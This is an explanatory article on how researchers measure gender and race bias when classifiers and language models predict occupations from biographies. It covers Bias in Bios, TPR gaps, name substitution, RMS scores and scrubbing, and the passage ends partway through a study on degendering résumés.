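# Gender and race bias in occupation predictions by language models: Bias in Bios, name-based tests and their measurement problems

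## What does it mean for an occupation prediction to be biased?

Occupation prediction is the task of naming a person's job from a text about them, usually a short professional biography. A language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others) can often do this even when the biography never states the job. Researchers use the task to test models for gender and race bias, but they use "bias" in two senses, and a model can be biased in one sense without being biased in the other. In the first sense, a model is biased if, for example, it recognises male surgeons as surgeons more often than it recognises female surgeons. In the second, it is biased if its answer changes when only a name or pronoun in the text changes, such as "he" to "she" or Greg to Lakisha.

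### How a model names a job

The older method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected several hundred thousand online biographies, removed the opening sentence that stated the person's job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. Their simplest classifier uses only which words occur in a biography. Training gives each word a weight for each occupation, so "patient" might count towards nurse and "courtroom" towards attorney. It adjusts these weights until the predictions fit the known jobs as closely as possible. Training isn't restricted to words about work, so if "she" helps to separate nurses from surgeons in the training texts, "she" gets a weight too.

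Current chatbots don't need this training. A researcher can ask for the occupation zero-shot, meaning with instructions but no examples. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, gave four small open models a biography, asked for the person's occupation, and added "No preambles. No explanations." Other prompts list the permitted occupations, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether "RN" counts as "nurse".

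It is also possible to skip the written answer and read the model's probabilities. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before it writes the next one it computes a score for every token it knows. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ of the competing occupations into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An and colleagues applied this to the occupation tokens and took the highest probability as the prediction. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, narrowed the choice to two related jobs, such as nurse and physician, shuffled their order, and compared the two scores. Suppose nurse scores 2.0 and physician 1.0, which gives nurse a probability of 73%. If a different name lowers nurse's score to 1.2, the probability falls to 55%, but the answer is still "nurse", so anyone who looked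 only at the answers would conclude that the name made no difference. When the two scores are nearly tied, a trivial shift can flip the answer.

### Counting whom the model gets right

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who really hold an occupation whom the model correctly assigns to it. The TPR gap is the rate for one group minus the rate for another, within one occupation. In symbols, with $Y$ for the real occupation, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer and $G$ for gender:

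$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\; Y=y)$$

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women},\,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men},\,y}$$

Take a test set with the biographies of 250 surgeons. The counts are invented.

| | Surgeons in the test set | Model answers "surgeon" | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Men | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The gap is 60% − 80%, or −20 percentage points, and the minus sign means that the model misses a larger share of the women. (Papers differ on the order of subtraction. Proskurina and colleagues subtract the women's rate from the men's.) The model gets 190 of all 250 surgeons right, or 76%. This overall accuracy is close to the men's rate because most of these surgeons are men, so it mostly hides the lower rate for women. Real gaps can be nearly as large. The word-counting classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the male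 surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones.

The TPR gap comes from a general fairness criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The full criterion, "equalized odds", requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. For surgeons, equal false positive rates would mean that the model wrongly labels the same share of female and male non-surgeons as surgeons. The TPR gap doesn't count false positives, so a program that answered "surgeon" to every biography would have a surgeon gap of zero, because its TPR would be 100% for both women and men.

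### Changing only the signal

The other kind of test changes a cue in the text, keeps every other word, and compares the answers. A cue is anything that signals a group, such as a name, a pronoun or a title like Ms. When the cue is a name, the test is called name substitution. An and colleagues put 470 first names into the same biographies, after removing the original names and pronouns. One biography described somebody on Long Island who works in food service and corporate wellness and coaches clients on nutrition. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie or Laquinta, but "personal trainer" when it was Hunter or Duc. That biography was picked as an illustration, but across all 270 dietitian biographies in the experiment, the TPR tended to be higher for names with a larger share of female bearers in the real world, with a correlation of 0.68.

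Two invented models can show how this differs from the TPR gap. Model A is the one above, and Model B is new. Each receives every biography twice, once with male cues and once with female cues.

| Answers of "surgeon" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 women's biographies, as written | 30 | 35 |
| The same 50 with male cues | 30 | 40 |
| 200 men's biographies, as written | 160 | 140 |
| The same 200 with female cues | 160 | 120 |
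| **TPR gap, texts as written** | 60% − 80% = −20 | 70% − 70% = 0 |
| **Female cues minus male cues, all 250 texts** | 76% − 76% = 0 | 62% − 72% = −10 |

Model A ignores names and pronouns, so it passes the substitution test. It still misses twice as large a share of the women as of the men, because other features of the women's biographies match the pattern it learned for surgeons less closely. Model B has no TPR gap, so an auditor who checked only that would find no bias, but a male cue adds ten points to any biography's score. The gap is zero only because the women's biographies in this made-up set happen to describe surgery more plainly, which offsets the effect of the female cue.

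In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained a word-counting classifier much like Model A on the same biographies and set the weights of all the gendered words on their list to zero. The gap from swapping cues was therefore zero for every occupation, but the ordinary TPR gap remained nonzero for most. They also trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, to classify occupations and measured both gaps. The gap from swapping cues was smaller for nearly all occupations, and for a few, including pastor and DJ, the two gaps indicated bias towards different genders.

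Chen and colleagues call the TPR gap a *statistical* measure and the swap a *causal* one. Defenders of the swap argue that real men's and women's biographies differ in many ways, so a TPR gap cannot show whether gender itself changed the predictions. Critics argue that swapping pronouns captures little of what gender involves. When De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a swap, between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. They interpreted this cautiously, as showing what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words, rather than if the person had been of the other gender. Such a person might have trained elsewhere, specialised differently and written another biography.

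A deeper disagreement arises because a model can gain accuracy by using gender. Suppose a text fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, the two jobs are equally common, and women make up 15% of surgeons and half of physicians. Given "she", the odds of surgeon against physician are 15 to 50, a 23% chance of surgeon. Given "he", they are 85 to 50, or 63%. On such texts, a program that always picks the likelier job will be right 67.5% of the time, against 50% for one that ignores the pronoun, but it will miss every woman surgeon. Both tests count that program as biased, but somebody who cares only about the error rate might call it well calibrated. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that such apparent disputes about formulas are really about values, since people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of fairness. That seems right here, and no further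 experiment would settle the disagreement.

### The experiment behind name substitution

The idea of varying only the name comes from research on employers and predates language models. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), a field experiment in Boston and Chicago. In this design, which social scientists call a correspondence audit, the experimenter sends employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership and counts the replies.

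Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs with close to 5,000 fictitious résumés adapted from those of real job seekers. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The four résumés were different documents, so no employer compared identical candidates, but the comparison was fair because random assignment spread good and bad résumés evenly over the two sets of names.

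Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. That gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks for white names, is about the increase that eight more years of experience would have produced. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names.

The result is visible only in the totals, though. About 88% of employers treated the two sets of names alike, mostly by calling nobody, while 8.4% favoured the white names and 3.5% the Black ones. The experimenters could have learned almost nothing from one employer's reply to one name, and a single striking answer from a chatbot is weak evidence for the same reason.

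Researchers have since used the same method, and some of the same names, to test language software. Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, found that a common list of names in such tests draws partly on Bertrand and Mullainathan. Testing a model is cheaper than testing employers, and it is easier to control. A researcher can put every name into the same text and record every answer, as An and colleagues did more than 3.5 million times for each of their models. But the results are less relevant to hiring, because a model's guess at an occupation is not a step towards a job, as an employer's callback is.

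### Why occupations

That difference corresponds to the distinction Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) draw in *Language (Technology) is Power* between allocational and representational harms. Allocational harms occur when an automated system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. Representational harms occur when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A surgeon may lose a job, for example, if a recruiter's search tool passes over her because she is a woman. When a chatbot makes every nurse in its stories a woman, the stories repeat a stereotype, even though no particular person immediately loses anything.

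Occupation predictions can involve both allocational and representational harms, which is much of their appeal as a test case. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) lists employment, with finance and housing, among the domains where allocational harms often arise. The association of nurses with women and engineers with men is also one of the most familiar stereotypes in research on language models. Each biography has a correct occupation, so researchers can count errors. They can also use government statistics on who works in each occupation. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), a study of job recommendations, compares its occupations with US labour statistics for 2023, in which women held 16.7% of architecture and engineering jobs. Such statistics describe an occupation as a whole and can't be used to determine whether the woman in a given biography is an engineer.

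It is less clear which harm a TPR gap measures. De-Arteaga and colleagues present theirs as evidence of *potential* allocational harm, because recruiters might use such classifiers to find candidates. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance between groups as representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category, "capability fairness", because researchers rarely benchmark real-world disparities and unequal performance is easier to test. The third view fits best, because a gap is a difference in how well a system works. It becomes an allocational harm when somebody uses the system to decide who gets an interview. Researchers have often not studied that step. Of the 146 papers on bias in language software that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 21% gave allocational harm as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce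 it.

This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity. The main threat to validity in name-substitution tests is a confound, something that varies with the group signal and could itself cause the difference. For instance, a name that suggests race may also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by looking up the education of mothers who had given their babies each name, and found little relationship between mothers' education and callbacks.

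## How does Bias in Bios measure gender bias?

Bias in Bios consists of biographies already published on the web, so building it didn't require inventing people or choosing names that signal a gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the biographies by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept lines of English text that began with two capitalised words resembling a name, followed by "is a" or "is an", an optional qualifier and a job title. The titles came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard list of occupations.

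The dataset's occupations are the 28 most common titles in a small part of the archive, after a few mergers. Economics professors, for example, count as professors. The researchers then searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 and removed duplicates, which they defined as entries with the same first name, last name and occupation and no conflicting middle name. This left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens, about a short paragraph. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400 biographies (nearly 30%), and rappers are the smallest, with 1,406.

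Bias in Bios infers each person's gender from the pronouns in their biography. Microsoft's published code for rebuilding the dataset records gender as "binary for simplicity". People usually write their own professional biographies, in the third person, so they probably chose the pronouns themselves, although De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't be sure who had written any given text. They also acknowledge that using only two genders erases people who fit neither.

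The search pattern limits whom the results describe. For example, the dataset leaves out a surgeon whose page opens with where she trained. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that the people in it differ from the workforce as a whole, and judge that this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems fair for the general question of whether errors differ by gender, but any particular percentage describes only people whose web pages fit the pattern.

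The researchers turned each biography into a test item by removing its first sentence and keeping the job title from it as the correct answer. Their hypothetical example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The classifier must predict "nurse" from the remaining text, which mentions an honours degree from Lehigh University in 1998 and years of work in weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. That text also includes the explicit gender indicators "She" and "Nancy". The researchers ran the experiment both with these indicators and with them deleted. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are from the version that keeps them.

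De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of the biographies (258,370) to train the classifiers, 10% (39,635) to check them during development, and the remaining 25% (99,335) to test them. They split each occupation in these proportions so that the two smaller sets would have enough people of each gender and occupation.

### Three ways to represent a biography

The study compares three classifiers, which differ mainly in how they turn words into numbers.

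The bag-of-words classifier is the word-counting one described earlier. For each of the 28 occupations, a logistic regression adds up the weights of the words present and converts the sum into a probability. The classifier then predicts the occupation with the highest probability. It ignores word order and treats "attorney" and "lawyer" as unrelated words, learning a separate weight for each.

The word-embedding classifier uses fastText, a published set of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The classifier averages the vectors of the different words in the biography and applies the same kind of logistic regression to the average. As a result, "attorney" and "lawyer" have similar effects on the prediction, but "she" and many other words that tend to occur near it may also have similar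 effects.

The recurrent network processes the words in order, once forwards and once backwards, and computes a vector $h^t$ for the word at position $t$ that also reflects the words around it. It then gives each position a weight $\alpha^t$, using the softmax formula so that the weights add up to one, and represents the whole biography as the weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha^t h^t$$

Researchers call these weights "attention" and can inspect them. When De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the network on part of Bill Gates's Wikipedia biography, it assigned very large weights to the words "software" and "architect" and predicted "software engineer".

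These methods are simple by current standards, but the language model BERT is only slightly more accurate on this task. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced a method for removing gender information from text representations, repeated the experiment on nearly the same biographies. Accuracy was 78.2% with bag of words, 78.1% with summed fastText vectors and 80.9% with BERT.

### The gap follows the share of women

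For each classifier, De-Arteaga and colleagues computed the TPR gap (women's rate minus men's) in each of the 28 occupations and plotted it against the percentage of women in that occupation. The gap tended to rise with the percentage of women, with a correlation of 0.85 for bag of words, 0.86 for word embeddings and 0.82 for the recurrent network. A correlation of 1 would mean that all 28 points lay on a rising straight line.

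So the classifiers tend to miss women in occupations where most people are men, and men in occupations where most people are women, rather than being uniformly worse at recognising women. *Null It Out* found the same pattern, with correlations of 0.894, 0.896 and 0.883 for its three representations. All six figures come from essentially one collection of biographies, so they are not fully independent, but they do show that the pattern doesn't depend on one type of classifier.

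The correlation also doesn't measure how large the gaps are. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its value, the correlation would stay the same. A correlation of 0.85 means that the gaps closely follow the gender balance of occupations, but only the gaps themselves show whether they are large.

A classifier's weights can show part of the cause. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, trained a one-layer classifier on the same data and examined how individual words affected its score for "surgeon". "She" and "her" had large negative weights, and "he" had a positive one. A woman's biography therefore needs more evidence that she is a surgeon than a man's does to get the same score.

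Chen and colleagues tested this link directly by multiplying the weights of all gender words in a bag-of-words classifier by a chosen factor and measuring the gaps again. Larger factors mostly produced larger TPR gaps, and a negative factor reversed their direction. This is evidence of construct validity, since a measure of gender bias should change when someone deliberately makes a classifier more biased. The response wasn't perfectly regular. For "physician", male and female words both had positive weights, but those of the female words were much higher, so a large negative factor produced a huge gap in one direction only.

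### How a gap makes an imbalance worse

Suppose a recruiter uses such a classifier to find surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove a small theorem about the surgeons it correctly finds. Write $\pi_{g,y}$ for the share of people in occupation $y$ who have gender $g$, and $\sim g$ for the other gender. If $g$ is the minority ($\pi_{g,y} < 0.5$) and has the lower TPR ($\mathrm{Gap}_{g,y} < 0$), then

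$$P(G=g \mid Y=\hat{Y}=y) < \pi_{g,y}$$

In words, the minority makes up an even smaller share of the correctly identified people than of the occupation. The proof takes two lines. By Bayes' theorem, the share of gender $g$ among the correctly identified is

$$P(G=g \mid Y=\hat{Y}=y) = \frac{\pi_{g,y}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y)}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for the other gender cancels the denominator:

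$$\frac{P(G=g \mid Y=\hat{Y}=y)}{P(G=\sim g \mid Y=\hat{Y}=y)} = \frac{\pi_{g,y}}{\pi_{\sim g,y}} \times \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\sim g,y}}$$

The last fraction is below one, so the ratio of minority to majority must fall.

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. The bag-of-words classifier correctly identifies 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male surgeons. Out of every 1,000 surgeons, it therefore identifies about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women make up 11.6% of the surgeons it identifies, which is about a fifth lower than their share of all surgeons in the test set.

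The inequality follows from arithmetic and holds for any selection process in which one group has a lower TPR, whether or not that group is a minority. The minority condition only makes "compounding" an accurate name for the result. The empirical finding is the correlation, which means that the group with the lower TPR is usually the one that was already rare. The theorem covers only correct identifications. A recruiter would see everybody the classifier had labelled a surgeon, including physicians and dentists labelled by mistake, so the gender balance of that list also depends on false positives.

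De-Arteaga and colleagues' objection to compounding an imbalance draws on an argument by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman defends a general duty not to make earlier injustices worse, and argues that policies with unequal effects are sometimes wrong for this reason. On that view, the surgeon result is an injustice only if past discrimination helps to explain why so few surgeons are women. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, replies that the history matters less than the consequences. Eidelson argues that inequalities along lines of race or gender are especially harmful, for instance because they feed self-confirming stereotypes, and that selection that reproduces them is objectionable even when every individual judgement is accurate.

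Hellman and Eidelson explain what could be wrong with a correct prediction, so their arguments apply mainly to harder cases than this one. The women whom the classifier misses are surgeons, so they have the simpler complaint that it misclassified them, and that it misclassifies women more often than men. The two arguments become important when somebody defends the use of gender because it raises overall accuracy.

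### Repeating the selection

De-Arteaga and colleagues then asked what would happen if people met such classifiers again and again. In their simulation, the people whom the recurrent network correctly identifies in one round become the whole pool of candidates for the next. The minority's share changes according to

$$\pi^{(t+1)} = \frac{\pi^{(t)}\,\mathrm{TPR}_g}{\pi^{(t)}\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-\pi^{(t)})(\mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{Gap}^{(t)})}$$

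The formula in the paper adds the gap where this one subtracts it. Under the paper's definition of the gap, adding it would make the minority grow, so this looks like a misprint. The gap changes from round to round, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the relation between gap and gender share and used it to predict the next gap. The same gap can come from different pairs of rates, such as 60% and 80% or 70% and 90%, so they reported a range of results for each starting point. The imbalances grew over ten rounds.

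If the two rates for surgeons stayed at 54.5% and 71%, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round, 9.2% after two, 7.2% after three and 1.2% after ten. In the simulation, the gap also widens as the share falls, which lowers the share further.

The simulation makes the strong assumption that anyone the classifier misses once leaves the pool permanently and that nobody new joins. In reality, a surgeon remains a surgeon after a search tool overlooks her, and medical schools keep training more. The simulation also uses a line fitted across different occupations to predict how the gap changes within one occupation. Nursing and surgery differ in many ways besides their share of women, so the gap for surgeons may not follow that line as women leave. The simulation shows that small losses can accumulate, but it can't be used to forecast the make-up of any profession.

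Proskurina and colleagues studied a different feedback loop, in which a model is trained on its own output. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 of the real biographies, with equal numbers for each occupation. They then had it generate new biographies and trained it on those, repeating this for five rounds and always testing on real biographies. Their aggregate gap score began at 13.18. When each synthetic biography started with the first 30 tokens of a real one, the score reached 19.38. When the model wrote from a job title and three examples, the score rose to 18.82 in the second round but was back at 13.45 by the fifth, while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

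In two milder versions, where every round of training restarted from the same earlier model, the final scores were 17.92 and 18.90. The gap therefore usually grew, and nurses and professors moved further in the directions they already leaned. But the score sometimes jumps by three or four points between neighbouring rounds, so the exact path means little. Because nobody leaves a candidate pool here, these results support a related idea but don't confirm the 2019 simulation.

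### Exchanging "he" and "she"

To isolate the effect of gendered words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and replaced the remaining gender indicators with those of the other gender. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies (about 5,500) with bag of words, 12.2% (about 12,100) with word embeddings and 4.6% (about 4,600) with the recurrent network.

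The word-embedding classifier's predictions change more than two and a half times as often as the recurrent network's, even though the three classifiers' correlations are almost the same. The correlation between a classifier's gaps and the gender balance of occupations is evidently a poor guide to how heavily the classifier relies on "he" and "she".

The comparison is slightly flawed. The original texts contained first names and the altered ones didn't, so removing the names, rather than switching the pronouns, may have changed some answers. The percentages also count every change, whether it corrected a mistake, introduced one or replaced one wrong answer with another.

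For a closer look, the researchers took the biographies that the bag-of-words classifier got right only after the exchange, and checked what it had answered before. These are the most frequent wrong answers:

| Whose biographies | Answer with the original words | Correct occupation, found only after the exchange | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | attorney | paralegal | 7.1% |
| Men | architect | interior designer | 4.7% |
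| Men | professor | dietitian | 4.3% |
| Men | photographer | interior designer | 3.5% |
| Men | teacher | yoga teacher | 3.3% |
| Women | model | rapper | 14.7% |
| Women | teacher | pastor | 8.5% |
| Women | professor | software engineer | 6.5% |
| Women | professor | surgeon | 4.8% |
| Women | physician | surgeon | 3.8% |

Among the female rappers whom the classifier recognised only once their biographies said "he", it had previously classified 14.7% as models; this is not a share of all female rappers. In every row, swapping the gender helped because it supplied the gender that is more common in the person's real job. Many of the pairs are also similar occupations, such as attorney and paralegal or physician and surgeon. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a classifier may use gender to separate such occupations when their gender balances are very different.

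### What the exchange cannot show

Exchanging the gendered words tests only their effect on the classifier's prediction, so it can't show whether the classifier would have recognised a female surgeon in the last row if she had been a man. De-Arteaga and colleagues call that question "arguably more interesting", but hold that nobody can answer it without also changing everything else that goes along with gender.

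For this point they cite Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, who separate a characteristic such as gender from its proxies, meaning observable things like a name that are linked to it. No experimenter can assign people a gender at random, and it is hard even to say what changing one person's gender would involve. Changing a proxy is much more manageable. Kilbertus and colleagues say that a predictor $R$ shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values $p$ and $p'$ of the proxy $P$,

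$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p'))$$

where $do(P=p)$ means that somebody sets the proxy to $p$, as opposed to merely observing it. Exchanging "he" and "she" is an intervention of this sort on the wording of a biography.

If women surgeons more often work in specialisms whose vocabulary the classifier associates with other jobs, this will widen the TPR gap, but exchanging pronouns won't reveal it. Specialism plays a part similar to that of department choice in a famous case that Kilbertus and colleagues discuss. In the 1970s Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the difference vanished, because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Whether the overall difference was unfair depends on whether one accepts the choice of department as an innocent explanation.

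Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more basic objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Causal diagrams of the Berkeley case treat sex as a separate trait that causes other things, such as a person's choice of department. The method assumes that any of these causal links could be changed while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society, and that without them, what remains no longer has the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. If they are right, "the same person, but male" is a confused description as well as an experiment nobody can run. Anyone can still replace "she" with "he" in a text, but the result is a finding only about words.

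### One score for 28 gaps

A table of 28 gaps is awkward when the aim is to compare classifiers, so Romanov and colleagues condensed them into the RMS gap, the root mean square of the TPR gaps over the set of occupations $C$:

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C}\mathrm{Gap}_{y}^2}$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) gap is the square root of the average squared gap. The researchers preferred it to a plain average because squaring gives more influence to large gaps, which they most wanted to reduce. Their classifier had an RMS gap of 0.173, or 17.3 percentage points, and its largest single gap was 51.1 points.

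Squaring removes the minus signs, so the score hides the direction of each gap. Here are three invented classifiers, each tested on four occupations:

| | Gaps (women minus men, in points) | Average gap | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | −10, −10, −10, −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Classifier D | +10, −10, +10, −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Classifier E | 0, 0, 0, −20 | −5 | 10 |

Classifier C is worse for women in every occupation. D favours women in half of the occupations and men in the other half. E has no gender gap except in one occupation, where the gap is large. All three have the same RMS gap.

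The formula also gives every occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people in the dataset have it. Bias in Bios has 84 professors for every rapper, but a ten-point gap for rappers adds as much to the score as a ten-point gap for professors. Equal weighting keeps professors from dominating the result, but it means that the RMS gap can't be read as the disadvantage of a typical person in the dataset.

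In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023), a classifier identified the correct occupation for 80.6% of women and 78.7% of men, a difference of about two points in women's favour. Its RMS gap was much larger, at 15.65 points, because gaps in opposite directions largely offset each other in the overall rates but can't do so once squared. A change can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), one debiasing method lowered the overall gap of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 6.05 to 5.72 points but raised its RMS gap from 28.50 to 30.41.

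*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) summarizes the gaps by their sum and by their correlation with the percentage of women in each occupation. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, as explained above, and the sum would be zero for Classifier D if the gaps are signed.

The RMS gap also doesn't measure how well the classifier works for either gender. Zhu and colleagues tried four debiasing methods on their classifier. One, designed to equalise true positive rates, reduced the RMS gap the most, from 15.65 to 11.98 points. But the share of women whose occupation the classifier predicted correctly fell from 80.6% to 73.4%, the share of men fell by about as much, and the gender gap grew in 39% of the occupations.

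## Why do gaps remain when names and pronouns are removed?

The simplest way to stop a classifier from using gender is to delete the words that state it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call scrubbing. They deleted each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They kept every other word, including "husband", "mother" and "actress", and trained and tested their three classifiers on the shortened biographies.

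Accuracy stayed about the same and the TPR gaps shrank, so scrubbing did some good at almost no cost. For some occupations, though, the gap was still very large, and the gaps still tended to rise with the percentage of women in the occupation:

| Correlation between TPR gap and percentage of women | Full text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
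| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain that some orchestras use to hide players at auditions. The jury can still hear the players' shoes, so orchestras often also roll out a carpet or ask players to take their shoes off.

### How much gender is left in the text

Scrubbing would close the gaps completely if, apart from the deleted words, women and men in the same occupation had the same kinds of biography. A trained classifier $f$ gives each text $x$ one answer, so its TPR for gender $g$ in occupation $y$ is the total probability of the texts that it labels $y$:

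$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = \sum_{x:\,f(x)=y} P(x \mid G=g,\; Y=y)$$

If scrubbed biographies had the same distribution for both genders within an occupation, the gap would be zero. A gap that remains after scrubbing, and is too large to be due to chance, therefore means that the texts still differ by gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for such differences by training classifiers to guess gender from scrubbed biographies. Occupation is itself a clue to gender, since most nurses are women, so they used equal numbers of women and men from each occupation. Their sample had 42,000 biographies, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. (The other seven occupations had too few people of one gender.) Random guessing would be right half the time, while the bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%. So many words correlated with gender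 that the researchers thought deleting them all would be infeasible.

These percentages are minimums, because a better model may detect clues that these two missed. In the doctoral thesis *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) replaced first names with "Sam" and used a dictionary to replace other explicit gender indicators. A classifier given the internal representations of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, predicted gender correctly for 96% of the original biographies and 79.8% of the neutralised ones. Accuracy on occupations barely changed, falling from 86.4% to 86%. Jourdan kept the real gender balance of each occupation, so the 79.8% should be compared with the 62% achievable by guessing gender from occupation alone.

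Leftover gender information doesn't have to produce a gap. If female physicians mentioned marathons more often than male ones, a gender classifier could use that, but an occupation classifier that gave "marathon" no weight would treat both groups alike.

### Words that stand in for "she"

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the recurrent network's attention weights to check whether the occupation classifier used such clues. They first added up the attention each word received when the network predicted gender from scrubbed text. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently received the most. They then compared an occupation classifier trained on full biographies with one trained on scrubbed biographies. The second gave "women" more attention in every occupation, and the other four words showed a similar shift. The researchers concluded that the network was using these words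 as substitutes for the deleted ones.

When the classifier trained on scrubbed biographies was given biographies that still contained "she", it placed a lot of attention on the word, even though "she" never appeared in its training data. This is probably because the classifier starts from fastText vectors, and the vector for "she" is similar to the vectors of words that did appear in training. The texts it later classifies therefore have to be scrubbed too.

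The attention weights are weaker evidence than they look. The weights in each biography add up to one, so deleting "she" raises the total weight on the other words, possibly including neutral ones. A large weight doesn't show which occupation the word made the network more likely to predict. The word "women" may also describe the work itself, as in the biography of a physician who specialises in women's health. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the network gave "women" some attention even in occupations with little or no gap. Replacing "husband" with "wife" in the scrubbed texts and counting how many predictions change would be a more direct test.

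### Three explanations

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why scrubbed biographies still differ: women and men may describe themselves differently, or they may have different specialisms within an occupation. Substitute words are a third possible source of the gaps. Imagine a surgeon whose scrubbed biography mentions a husband, describes her as compassionate and says that she runs a breast clinic. If the classifier calls her a physician, any of these details could be responsible, and whether the mistake counts as bias depends on the test:

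| What cost her the label "surgeon" | Does it count towards a TPR gap? | Would changing only the cue reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Husband", as a substitute for "she" | Yes | Yes, if the tester also changes "husband" to "wife" |
| "Compassionate", a matter of self-description | Yes | Only if the tester treats writing style as a cue |
| "Breast clinic", a matter of specialism | Yes | No, because changing it would describe a different job |

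All three count towards the TPR gap, which seems right even for specialism, since a breast surgeon is a surgeon. But the remedies differ. If specialism is the cause, the remedy is probably to add more biographies of breast surgeons to the training data, and deleting gendered words won't help much.

Bias in Bios can't separate these explanations because it records only a person's occupation and gender. A researcher could test specialism by linking physicians' biographies to a licensing register and comparing women and men in the same specialism. To test self-description, the researcher could have one writer compose everyone's biography from the same standard form. If the gap disappeared, the likely cause would be how people write about themselves.

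Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, came close to the first of these designs with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. They matched each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study and similar skills and experience, producing 174,000 pairs. They then trained classifiers to guess gender and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's. Random guessing scores 0.5.

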